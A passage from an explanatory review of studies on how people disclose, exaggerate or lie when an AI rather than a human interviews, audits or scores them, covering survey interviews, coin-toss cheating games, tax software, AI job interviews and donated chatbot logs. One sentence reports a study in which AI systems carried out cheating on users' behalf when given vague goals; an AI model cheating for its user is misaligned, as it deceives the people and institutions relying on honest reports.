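| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Participants wrote 65% more to the AI over a whole interview, but a quarter less per answer. The AI collected more text because it asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time. Seven of its 20 interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions, so the total partly reflects a limit the researchers chose.

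The difference in the length of individual answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.41 after correcting for testing nine outcomes, about 0.10 without the correction). With 41 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The result is consistent with the earlier finding by Kleinert's team that students write a little less when they think their partner is an AI.

The difference in specificity is similarly uncertain. The confidence interval includes an advantage for human interviewers of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, so the result does not establish that the two kinds of interviewer elicit equally detailed answers.

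The chat window also had a button for skipping a question. Five of the 20 people interviewed by the AI used it, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did (p = 0.021, without correction for multiple tests). Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may have fewer social consequences, that people may have treated the interview more like a survey, or that they may have tired of repetitive follow-ups.

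If the first explanation is right, an AI interviewer could reduce disclosure and improve truthfulness at the same time, because a person who can easily refuse has less need to make something up. But people skipped only about 3% of the questions the AI asked. And in the British skills survey, people refused to state their pay less often online than face to face, so removing the human interviewer doesn't always lead to more refusals.

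The researchers discarded four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. Their results therefore describe the AI when it works properly. *AInterviewer* (2026) appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, so its very similar figures do not independently confirm the results.

Typing may also have put the human interviewers at a disadvantage. Geiecke and Jaravel had eight sociology PhD students grade transcripts from four kinds of interview without telling them which was which. The graders scored each interview against what a human expert could have achieved in person, with 3 meaning an average expert and 5 the best. The human interviewers were current or recent PhD students.

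| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| AI interviewer | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Each average is based on only 15 to 17 grades, with a standard error of about 0.3, so the differences between human and AI within each column could be chance. The 1.3-point drop for humans who had to type is much less likely to be chance, which suggests that a typed experiment compares the AI with humans well below their best. However, the grades measure how skilful the interviewer seemed on paper, and a skilful interviewer can still get false answers.

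### Compared with a form

Geiecke and Jaravel used an AI to interview a sample of 466 Americans about what makes their lives meaningful. People wrote 142% more words to the AI than others wrote in ordinary text boxes, which is not surprising because the AI could ask for examples. More importantly, sociologists thought the interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views than the text boxes did.

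NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran a much larger experiment to find out what follow-up questions add. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 American adults to three versions of an online survey. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and the respondent's occupation. *Survey Research Methods* published the final paper in August 2026.

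The first group answered the standard questions with no follow-ups. In the second group, a chatbot categorized each open answer and asked the person to confirm the category. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail or for a more relevant answer. It could ask only one follow-up after each question.

Follow-up requests for detail led people to give more specific answers about national problems and the economy, and more reasons for their views. Other quality ratings, including relevance and completeness, did not change. The words people added were much like those in everyone else's answers, so the follow-ups produced fuller explanations but did not clearly add new ideas. They also doubled the average chat length from three to six minutes, and slightly more people quit at the first question (an increase of 2 to 3 percentage points).

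The confirmation questions are more worrying for accuracy. Respondents accepted nearly all the chatbot's categories, but independent human coders, who read a sample of the same answers, often disagreed with those categories.

| Subject of the answer | Chatbot's categories that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's categories that most human coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 95.9% | 79.7% |
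| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Reason for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Preferred news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because people know better than a coder what they meant by a short answer. But the coders chose "none of the above" for 10 to 40% of answers, while respondents chose it less than 5% of the time, so many people seem to have accepted a category that didn't really fit.

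Reading a summary back to respondents can catch some of an AI's mistakes, but these results suggest that it will miss many. These respondents had little reason to be embarrassed about their job titles or the news they watch, whereas a patient whose chatbot describes him as a "social drinker" has an extra reason to agree, because the description is flattering.

### Telephone calls, and speech against typing

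In the second round of *AI Telephone Surveying*, an AI called 104 members of an American survey panel. Seventy picked up, and 29 of them hung up during the introduction, in which the AI identified itself as an AI. Of the 41 who answered at least one question, 30 finished and 11 (27%) quit partway through. The paper cites an older study in which 24% of respondents quit a recorded-voice survey and only 2% quit an interview with a human. The surveys differed too much for a fair comparison, and the AI's had up to 123 questions, but hang-ups clearly remained a problem.

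People who dislike talking to machines may never reach the sensitive questions. The researchers had also called only people who preferred telephone surveys and had not opted out of automated ones. High candour among those who stay on the line would therefore be a poor guide to what the whole panel would say.

The comfort ratings described earlier may also be biased against the AI, because a human interviewer collected them by telephone and people who had preferred the AI might have been too polite to tell her. But she spoke only to people who had been willing to answer at least one of the AI's questions, which probably made the AI look better.

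In autumn 2025, Wuttke and colleagues used AI to interview 571 people in Germany about migration, randomly assigning them to speak, type or choose between the two. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire. Those who finished the AI interview rated it at least as highly as the questionnaire, though the share who finished differed between the three groups. In the transcripts, people with similar questionnaire scores sometimes gave very different reasons for their views.

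Some people hide their opinions on migration from an interviewer. But everyone in this study gave both sets of answers to a computer, so the study cannot show whether they would have expressed milder views to a human.

Whether people speak or type can easily distort comparisons of answer length. In *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, Valli (2026) analysed 252 interviews in which people spoke, typed or could do either. Those who spoke used 236% more words than those who typed, but researchers assigned only 28% more themes to the spoken answers.

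People rated themselves about equally willing to open up whether they spoke or typed, and 55% said they would rather type, for comfort and privacy. The extra words in speech are therefore not evidence that people were more willing to reveal things, and a researcher comparing a spoken interview with a typed one could mistake longer answers for greater openness.

### Some people open up, others keep it short

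People can react in opposite ways to the same interviewer, which an average may not show. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, 5 of the 15 participants said they were more at ease or more willing to open up because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. One, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the bot never seemed confused or impatient. But another participant said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers".

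It isn't clear that participants held back. Their typical answer to the bot had 18.4 words, almost the same as the 18.6 words they used with a human researcher afterwards, although that conversation was on a different subject. The bot also rarely asked for more depth, which may partly explain the shallow answers. A researcher stayed on the video call throughout, silently taking notes. Some participants apparently still felt unobserved, but they were discussing their use of AI tools, which is not a very sensitive subject.

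Nesta, a British innovation agency, found a similar split. Guillaud, again drawing on Sarah O'Connor's column in the *Financial Times*, reports that Nesta's first AI interviews produced brief and superficial answers, and that some participants used ChatGPT to look for the "right" answers. In later trials, which included vulnerable groups, people could reply with voice messages. Participants sceptical of AI still gave short or direct answers, while others found the AI less judgmental and thought it easier to share their experiences without looking another person in the eye.

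Mallory Durran of Nesta also says that people who could use their own language gave much richer information than in face-to-face interviews. This helps an agency that can't find enough interviewers who speak Somali or Polish, but it may have little to do with talking to a machine, since a human interviewer who spoke the language might have done just as well. The column gives no published figures for these general impressions, so they can't show how common each reaction was.

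The researchers who studied the bot-led interviews point out that the same person could admit something more readily to a bot and still explain it in less detail. This fits the theories that people feel less fear and make less effort with a bot, and it means the split may not be simply about personality.

### Longer, more revealing or more accurate?

The classroom study, Guven and colleagues, Geiecke and Jaravel, Barari and colleagues, and Valli all measured answer length in words or characters. AI interviewers collect more text than forms do, and can collect more than a human who has to type. No study in this section shows that people give longer answers to an AI than to a human when the channel and the number of questions are the same.

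These trials recorded which kind of interviewer people said they preferred, but none measured whether people admit more embarrassing behaviour to a language model than to a human. In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (2023), Chopra and Haaland had an AI interview 381 people about why they did not own stocks, and reported that a majority of respondents strictly preferred AI interviews to human ones. Participants in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) felt comfortable sharing information with both humans and chatbots, but favoured chatbots for personal thoughts because chatbots do not judge. Some of the French voters whom Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed a week before the 2024 election gave the same reason.

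People who state a preference just after an AI interview are comparing it with a human interview they have only imagined. They also agreed to take part, so they may like AI more than most people do. Zhang and Zhu found that actual disclosure works differently from the intention to disclose, which is another reason not to treat these preferences as behaviour.

Safety rules can prevent researchers from seeing the most sensitive disclosures. In their interviews about meaning in life, Geiecke and Jaravel told the model to flag answers that might indicate depression. When it flagged one, the program ended the chat and displayed links to mental health services. This is sensible when researchers can't offer help, but the interview stopped just when a person might have been starting to open up. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* advises against using AI interviews as the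 only method when a study involves sensitive topics.

No trial described here checked what people said about themselves against independent records. Barari and colleagues tested whether the chatbot had classified answers correctly, not whether the answers were true. Geiecke and Jaravel asked people how well the interview had captured their views, but the same tendency to say yes could inflate those ratings.

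Chopra and Haaland came closest to testing truthfulness. More than half a year after the interviews, 266 of their participants took a follow-up survey in which real money depended on their answers. It measured, for example, their demand for insurance against losses and how much they would pay for an investment course. What people had said in the interviews predicted their economic behaviour, which is decent evidence that they had not simply invented their reasons. But the interviews could predict behaviour on average even if many individual answers were false, and few people have a strong motive to lie about why they don't own stocks. The study also had no human interviewer for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI got more truthful answers than a human would have.

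Some researchers test AI interviewers on simulated respondents, which are language models playing the part of people. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated person 200 invented memories and six traits, such as talkativeness and memory. They also ran real studies with 450 people and five AI interviewers. Across 12 measures of interview quality, the simulated results correlated with the real ones at an average of 0.86. A simulation this good lets researchers check at low cost whether an interviewer asks leading or confusing questions before they use it on real people.

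The simulation can't measure whether people disclose more to a machine, because Ivey and colleagues set each simulated person's willingness to disclose, one of the six traits, to low, medium or high. They also marked some memories as sensitive, which made the model less likely to share them. A researcher can use this to see how an interviewer handles a reluctant respondent. But to simulate a patient who is less reluctant with a chatbot than with a doctor, the researcher would have to choose the size of the difference. It can't be estimated from the studies with real people either, since all 450 talked to an AI.

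## When shading the truth pays: cheating experiments and job interviews

Participants in the trials of language-model interviewers had little to gain by lying, but a job applicant may have a lot to gain. For example, fear of disapproval may stop an applicant from telling a recruiter that his last employer fired him, but it may also stop him from falsely claiming a degree he never finished. An interviewer that made him less afraid could therefore make him more likely to admit the firing and also more likely to lie about the degree.

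Most of the evidence so far concerns people hiding something embarrassing. To find out whether machines also make people more willing to lie, researchers have to study situations where people can gain by lying. Economists create these situations in the laboratory with small sums of money, and they arise naturally in job interviews.

### Coin tosses that nobody else sees

In a typical cheating game, people toss a coin in private and earn money for reporting, say, heads. Nobody can prove that a particular person lied, but about half of an honest group would report heads. Höglinger and Jann used the same idea with a die.

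Suppose 100 people toss a coin ten times each and earn money for every head. Of the 1,000 tosses, about 500 should be heads and 500 tails. If the group reports 600 heads, people probably turned about 100 of the 500 tails into heads, a cheating rate of 20%. In general, let *p* be the share of tosses that people report as wins and *m* the share of losing tosses that they misreport. If nobody reports a win as a loss, then

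*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1

The 20% is the share of losing tosses that were misreported, so it doesn't show how many people lied. The same figure would result if 20 people claimed ten heads regardless of what they tossed, or if 100 people each lied about a fifth of their tails. Roughly one honest group in ten would also report 520 heads or more by chance, which would look like a cheating rate of at least 4%.

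In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche had 468 students in Zurich play this game from home for two Swiss francs (about two dollars) per winning toss. Some reported their tosses to an experimenter by voice call or typed chat. Others called an automated system that played the experimenters' recorded prompts, or filled in an online form. In every condition they only had to give "heads" or "tails" for each toss, and the researchers had promised not to ask about the results. There were two rounds a year apart, and both included the voice call and the form.

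| How students reported | Students | Tosses reported as wins | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a human | 152 | 53.5% and 54.0% | 7.0% and 8.0% |
| Typed chat with a human | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call to an automated voice | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 62.0% and 61.3% | 24.0% and 22.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of call in the second round, because students spoke and heard the experimenters' voices in both. The cheating rate was 8.0% with the human and 20.2% with the automated system (p = 0.025). The confidence intervals for the two groups imply that the true gap could be from about 1 to 24 percentage points. Talking to a machine probably increased cheating, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The abstract's figure of "about three times more" comes from comparing the human call with the form, which gave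 almost the same result in both rounds.

Students who heard a recorded human voice cheated about as much as those who filled in the silent form. This differs slightly from the survey of university graduates, where the accuracy of answers to the recorded voice fell between that for the human caller and that for the web form.

Reporting to a machine seems to have increased big lies more than small ones. About 5.5% of honest people would get eight or more wins by luck, but 8.4% of students who reported to a human claimed that many, as did 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins were also more common than chance would predict, but by about the same amount in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that students worried about what the experimenter would think of them, since nine heads out of ten looks suspicious and six doesn't. Fear of punishment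 is a worse explanation because nobody could catch a student lying, and students who disliked risk did not react more strongly to the human.

The fear of judgment that makes people hide their drinking also seems to make them avoid claims that look like lies, and a machine can weaken both habits.

News accounts tend to describe these rates as shares of people. The University of Michigan School of Information, for example, writes that 9% of participants cheated with a person and 22% with a bot, but those figures match the shares of losing tosses that students misreported. The share of students who lied at least once could be much higher, since many may have changed only a toss or two.

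### Cheaters prefer the form

In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues asked whether dishonest people seek out machines. They had 380 other students report ten coin tosses on an online form. The students then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report those results on the form or in a call to the experimenter.

The students split almost evenly overall, but they were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed the first time. A student who claimed ten wins was about 19 percentage points more likely to choose it than one who claimed five. Some students who claimed many wins were honest and lucky, so the real link between cheating and choosing the form is probably stronger.

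An organisation that lets people choose between a human and a machine could easily misread the results. If people who choose the machine are less honest, the machine may have made them so, or it may have attracted people who already planned to lie. The researchers suggest that a firm could even use the choice to decide whom to audit, but it would wrongly suspect many people, since half the students chose the form and many of them were presumably honest.

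### Experiments that disagree

Two earlier experiments, by Abeler and colleagues (2014) and by Conrads and Lotz (2015), found no significant difference in honesty between reporting by telephone and by computer. Maréchal and colleagues point out that both experiments replaced a human with a machine and speech with text at the same time. This doesn't explain the different results very well, because their own comparison of the call with the form also made both changes and produced a large gap.

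The study populations may matter more. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, note that Abeler and colleagues observed hardly any cheating. If those participants were honest even with a computer, removing the human listener isn't enough to make everyone cheat. It may only lead people to cheat if they were already tempted.

Biener and Waeber (2020), in *Man vs. Machine*, had people tell either a human or a chatbot the result of a private random draw that determined their pay. They also varied whether the partner could show agency, roughly the ability to think and act for itself. People were least honest with a chatbot that could not show agency and most honest with a human who could. A later version of the research found that signs of agency made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots.

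The later version also found that people were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a human, but in the Zurich experiment they cheated about twice as much on the form. The results may differ because the experiments drew on different kinds of people. If the later finding is right, the absence of a listener can't be the whole reason people lie to chatbots. Perhaps they see a form as an official document and a chatbot as something they can fool, but that is a guess.

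People can also be more honest with a machine present than when they are alone. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite experiments in which people cheated less in the presence of a robot or an animated figure that signalled awareness of what was going on, even if it could not intervene. This is compatible with the finding that people cheat more with a machine than with a human, because a robot that seems to be watching could well deter cheating more than an empty room does but less than a human observer does.

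### Telling the tax software

Lying on a tax return carries higher stakes, but the best-known study of lying to tax software used a hypothetical case rather than real returns. LaMothe and Bobek (2020) gave 211 people a story about a taxpayer who had not yet reported $5,000 of income. In one version, tax software asked her whether she had more income to declare, and in the other, a human tax preparer asked by email. People who read the software version were significantly more likely to think that the income would go unreported, as law professor Kathleen DeLaney Thomas explains in Jotwell.

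Participants thought the human would be more likely to notice a lie and would feel warmer and more personal to deal with. LaMothe and Bobek's analysis suggests that both beliefs contributed to the difference. The coin game had ruled out the first belief as an explanation, because the experimenters could not detect lies in any condition, so the two studies are about somewhat different things, although reviews often cite them together.

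People in the tax study were also predicting what somebody else would do, and such predictions can greatly overstate a difference. When Maréchal and colleagues asked online workers to guess the results of the coin game, the workers expected an average of 7.3 reported wins with the automated voice and 5.9 with the human. The real figures were about 6.0 and 5.4, so the workers got the direction right but predicted a gap more than twice as large as the real one.

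### When someone checks

In the coin game, lying carried no risk. But tax offices, insurers and employers can often check what people tell them, and people may expect a machine to be better at this than a human. That would give them a reason to lie less to the machine, even if they feel less ashamed of lying to it.

In Protte and Mir Djawadi's cheating experiment, participants saw a random draw in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number, but an auditor might check the report and impose a large fine if it was false. The researchers varied whether the auditor was a human or a machine, and whether participants knew exactly how the checking worked.

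People told bigger lies to a machine auditor than to a human one when the rules were vague, but the amount they cheated did not differ significantly when the rules were clear. Under vague rules, fewer people exaggerated a little with the machine than with the human, and more either told the truth or claimed the maximum. People also told the machine bigger lies when the rules were vague than when they were clear.

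A possible reason is that a modest lie makes sense only if the auditor judges whether a report looks plausible, as a human might. Someone who thinks a machine checks reports at random, or against a record, may conclude that a small lie is as risky as a large one and gains less. The experiment did not establish that participants reasoned this way, but it suggests that secrecy about how an automated check works can backfire.

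Murakami and Taguchi, in *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?*, also found that participants playing taxpayers complied less when the auditor was a computer than when it was another participant. Shame is one possible explanation. Another is that participants expected a computer to audit them at a different rate than a human would, which would change their best strategy.

People also cheat more when they delegate a task to an AI and let it do the cheating, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. Over 80% cheated when they only set the machine a goal, which was the vaguest kind of instruction. Articles about "AI and dishonesty" often put this finding next to the coin-toss results, but it is little evidence of whether people lie to a machine that asks them questions, because here the machine cheated on their behalf.

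### Applicants who know that an AI will score them

Job interviews are messier than coin tosses because everybody expects applicants to promote themselves. This impression management can be honest, as when an applicant picks her best project to talk about, or deceptive, as when she claims to have led a project she only joined.

Many companies now use one-way video interviews, in which the applicant sees a question such as "Why should we hire you?" and records an answer. Either a recruiter or an AI evaluator assesses the recording later. Since no human is listening during the recording in either case, researchers can change who or what evaluates the answers while keeping the interview the same.

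Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of online job seekers in *From Opacity to Transparency*. According to Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, applicants reported considerably more exaggeration and deceptive embellishment when they knew that an AI would evaluate their videos than when they expected a human. The researchers' analysis of the videos and answers agreed with these self-reports.

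The AI evaluator, which is popular in the industry, rated applicants who stretched the truth as highly as those who earnestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down and gave their best ratings to applicants who seemed authentic. Embellishing was therefore a fairly good strategy with the AI, even if applicants didn't know it.

In a further experiment, the researchers told one group of applicants that the AI would analyse their facial expressions, the sentiment of what they said and specific keywords, and would rate them on teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. These applicants behaved as authentically as those who expected a human evaluator, so the explanation seems to have removed the extra embellishment.

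Uncertainty explains this result better than the idea that applicants exaggerated only because a machine can't disapprove of them, since the AI couldn't disapprove before or after the explanation. Applicants who did not know the criteria seem to have tried everything they could think of, and they told the researchers that they had to embellish to do well in an unpredictable environment. Protte and Mir Djawadi found much the same pattern with their auditors, in that people lied more to the machine only when the rules were vague.

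The explanation could also have changed which tricks applicants used. An applicant who knows that the system counts keywords and analyzes faces can insert the right words and smile more without making a false claim. *From Opacity to Transparency* acknowledges that openness about the criteria could encourage opportunism. Whether that matters depends on what the employer wants from the interview, since keyword stuffing makes a score less useful, while a false qualification can get an unqualified person hired.

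The findings are mixed. Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, cite earlier work in which automated evaluation tended to reduce deception in recorded interviews. Human raters in that work were also bad at spotting deception, whereas the human evaluators in the study by Lakhiwal and colleagues seemed able to spot it. Applicants' beliefs about the software could explain some of the disagreement. They have a reason to be careful if they think it can detect lies from their faces, but if they think it matches words to a list, they have a reason to say whatever might be on the list.

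### What applicants do to get past the software

Sakib and colleagues also studied applicants outside experiments, collecting 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about one-way AI interviews from January 2023 to March 2025 and then interviewing 17 people. Applicants often expected something like a conversation with ChatGPT and were disappointed by a rigid system that did not acknowledge what they said. Some used workarounds and deception, which they justified by saying the process was unfair.

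About 24% of the Reddit entries concerned strategic self-presentation, and about 25% concerned feeling disrespected. These shares varied widely by forum. Self-presentation accounted for 38% of entries on r/interviews, where people go for advice, but only 11% on r/antiwork, where people go to complain about employers. On r/antiwork, 44% of entries concerned disrespect.

These percentages don't measure how many applicants lie, because people post about interviews that annoyed them or that they want to beat. They do suggest resentment as a motive, which the coin game left out. A student who claims nine heads is taking money from researchers who have treated him decently, while an applicant who thinks a company couldn't be bothered to send a human may feel he owes it less honesty. None of the experiments described here separates this resentment from uncertainty about the criteria, and explaining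 the criteria could reduce both.

### Honest scores and useful scores

Employers mostly care whether an assessment predicts who will do well, which is different from whether applicants told the truth. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) compared a chatbot's personality assessment with traditional psychometric tests used in hiring. According to Causal Map's *People are often more candid with machines than with other people. Why?* (2025), the chatbot assessment was less prone to social desirability bias but also predicted less well.

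The traditional tests are questionnaires, so this comparison is between a chatbot and a form, not a chatbot and a human. The reduction in bias is still interesting because most survey experiments found that forms already remove much of the pressure to look good. It may be harder to give a flattering answer to a chatbot's open question than to rate how strongly you agree that you are hard-working, because the desirable answer is less obvious.

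The weaker prediction could mean that the chatbot measured personality less precisely, or that self-flattering answers on ordinary tests carry useful information. People who know which answers an employer wants to hear may also know how an employer wants them to behave, which could help them at work. In that case, getting more honest answers would make the scores less useful.

For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 3,296 applicants for real technology jobs in the United States. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters each scored the same 1,019 completed interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job a year later and how senior it was.

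Recruiters' scores changed with the time of day, and a strong or weak first answer affected how they judged the rest of the interview. They also gave most people similar marks, so it was harder to tell good applicants from average ones. An AI could easily make better predictions than these recruiters without being any better at noticing exaggeration.

The career outcomes came from LinkedIn, where people write their own profiles. An applicant who inflates his experience in an interview may also inflate his job title online, which would make a high score from the AI look accurate. High scores from recruiters who were fooled would look accurate too, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But if humans are better at penalising embellishment, as Lakhiwal and colleagues found, the measure could favour the AI somewhat.

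Many applicants in the experiment never answered the questions. Compared with having no interview, a one-way recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, while a live online interview with a human reduced it by 17. These figures imply that about 85% continued with no interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with a recorded one. The 68% figure is the least certain because the live group had only 94 people.

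The recorded interviews also deterred highly qualified applicants, and deterred women somewhat more than men. In a separate experiment with imagined scenarios, more than 600 people who had shown interest in the jobs tended to see recorded interviews as less fair. They also thought companies invited more candidates to them, making competition tougher. Any study of honesty in recorded interviews therefore covers only applicants willing to sit through one. These could be the most motivated applicants, who may also be the most ready to exaggerate.

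### When the AI asks and a human decides

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a more positive result from the largest hiring experiment. It covered 70,884 applications to a recruitment firm that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI identified itself as an AI at the start and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters.

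Applicants in all three groups knew that a human recruiter would review their interview together with a standardised test and decide whether to make an offer. Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a human, a relative increase of 12%. The recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to start it and stay for at least a month.

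Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to be employed a month later. If both figures rose by the same proportion, people who started were about equally likely to stay whether the AI or a person had interviewed them, so the retention figure doesn't show that the AI found more loyal workers. The firm got more workers mainly because recruiters made more offers and more of the people who accepted started the job.

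Jabarian has since reported that the retention advantage lasted up to four months and that the two groups of employees were equally productive. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026), he attributes the results to consistency. The AI covered more of the required topics and varied less in how it asked about them, which he thinks helps candidates reveal their "true type". The difference in coverage was fairly small, though, with 42% of the AI's interviews meeting the researchers' definition of comprehensive, against 39% of the recruiters'.

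Jabarian and Henkel did not measure whether applicants told the truth, but their results provide some indirect evidence. Anyone who received an offer still had to pass job-specific checks and complete training before starting. If the AI had let through many more applicants with invented qualifications than human interviewers did, more of them should have failed these steps. Instead, a slightly larger share started work. That makes a large increase in serious lies unlikely, though applicants could still have told many small lies about their enthusiasm for customer service.

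Lying was also less useful here than in many interviews. Recruiters could hear how well an applicant spoke, and they had scores from a test of language and analytical skills. When the AI had done the interview, they relied less on the interview score and more on the language test, which is difficult to fake.

Recruiters may also have judged the two kinds of interview differently. The only human-led interviews they assessed were ones they had conducted themselves, whereas they reviewed the AI-led ones afterwards. They scored the AI's interviewees higher, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones. Recruiters may be harsher when they have just sat through an awkward conversation than when they review one later. The later outcomes suggest that the extra offers were not mistakes, but they don't prove that the AI got better information from people.

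After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, and they report that the firm had no role in the analysis.

Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and they had lower language and analytical scores than those who picked a human. Their choice resembles that of the Zurich students who chose the form after claiming a lot of wins, but a low test score is not a sign of dishonesty. Weaker applicants may find a machine less intimidating. In the group that had no choice, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, a far smaller share than gave up on recorded interviews in the American experiment.

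### Why the hiring results can both be right

Lakhiwal and colleagues found more embellishment with AI, while Jabarian and Henkel found better hiring outcomes. The two studies gave the AI different jobs.

| | Who asked the questions | Who judged the answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakhiwal and colleagues | A recording system, in every group | An AI or a human | More embellishment for the AI, unless applicants knew its criteria |
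| Dukanovic and Krpan | A chatbot, compared with a questionnaire | Automated assessment or a standard test | Less social desirability bias with the chatbot, but weaker prediction |
| Avery and colleagues | A recording system or a human | Both an AI and recruiters | Many applicants avoided recorded interviews; the AI's scores predicted careers better |
| Jabarian and Henkel | An AI or a human | A human, in every group | More offers and more people starting work after AI interviews |

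Applicants in the Philippines had to convince a human whether a human or an AI interviewed them, so an implausible story could lose them the job either way. Applicants who expected the AI evaluator thought only software would assess their answers, and they didn't know what would earn a good rating. They had good reason to behave differently, even though no human was listening in either version of their interview.

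The format probably matters too. An AI that asks questions live can request an example, which makes an invented achievement harder to sustain, while a system that only records answers doesn't follow up. The studies also differed in their samples, countries and jobs, so who judges the answers may not fully explain the results. A cleaner experiment would vary whether an AI or a human asks the questions and whether an AI or a human scores the answers, and would check applicants' claims against their employment and education records.

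Until someone runs that experiment, the Philippine results are good evidence for letting an AI conduct structured interviews that recruiters then review. They are much weaker evidence for letting it also make the hiring decision, because the applicants knew they had to persuade a human reviewer.

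## What people tell deployed chatbots, and who can read it

Outside the laboratory, people talk to chatbots about real debts, symptoms and divorces, and companies keep the conversations. Researchers have obtained large numbers of these conversations, often by paying users to share them. These records show what people write when no experimenter chooses the topic, but researchers can't compare them with what the same people told their doctors and friends, because nobody recorded that.

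### How much people disclose

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with older OpenAI models. Users got free access to the models in return for letting the collectors share what they wrote. Software flagged identifying details, such as names, in over 70% of the queries, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic such as sexual preferences or drug use.

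Neither figure is a good measure of how much users confessed. Many of the names appeared in stories that users had requested, and may belong to invented characters. One query counted as a healthcare topic was about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia, which reveals little about the user. Some users may also have chosen WildChat to hide erotic or forbidden requests from OpenAI, which would make such requests more common in the collection than in ordinary chatbot use.

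People who donate old conversations wrote most of them before they knew a researcher would read them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues obtained full ChatGPT histories from 300 people in the United States and Europe (*Bowling with ChatGPT*, 2026). Zaman and Garimella collected histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan (*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, 2026). *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) looked for health information in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations.

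| | What counted as disclosure | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | A sensitive topic | Almost 15% of queries |
| Karnam and colleagues | Personal data, including location | 35% of conversations |
| Zaman and Garimella | Personal information of 20 kinds | 34.5% of messages |
| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | Explicit personal health information | 21% of conversations |

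The percentages aren't comparable, because each team counted something different. The teams also relied on automatic classifiers, and Karnam and colleagues' classifier was right about personal data 79% of the time. Much of what they counted is fairly harmless. For example, diets, workouts, sleep and supplements made up the second-largest category of health information.

Karnam and colleagues found that disclosure became more common and more varied over time. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The participants were heavy users who agreed to hand over everything for a few dollars, so people with a lot to hide are probably missing from the sample.

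### Character.AI

Some of the most intimate records come from Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the service. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that 244 of them donated chat transcripts, but the researchers' manuscript says 237.

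Only 12% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described them with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People sought emotional or social support in 80% of the donated sessions. Among the conversations with the most self-disclosure, 61% dealt with emotional distress, 18% with suicidal thoughts and 17.5% with substance use. However, 68% of all sessions included romantic role-play and 31% included dark or taboo role-play, so users may have made some of these disclosures in character.

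In the paper, greater willingness to disclose went with lower wellbeing among the roughly 130 people who mainly wanted companionship (a slope of about −0.30), but with slightly higher wellbeing among everyone else (0.08). When the researchers instead identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. According to Stanford's account, which is broader than the paper's result, people who were more willing to share sensitive information tended to have lower wellbeing.

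The survey also can't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy. Lonely people may have more troubles to talk about and fewer friends to tell, and users with smaller social networks were more willing to disclose. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Following people over time gives better evidence, but other changes in their lives could still explain both the chatting and the unhappiness.

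### Would they have told a human less?

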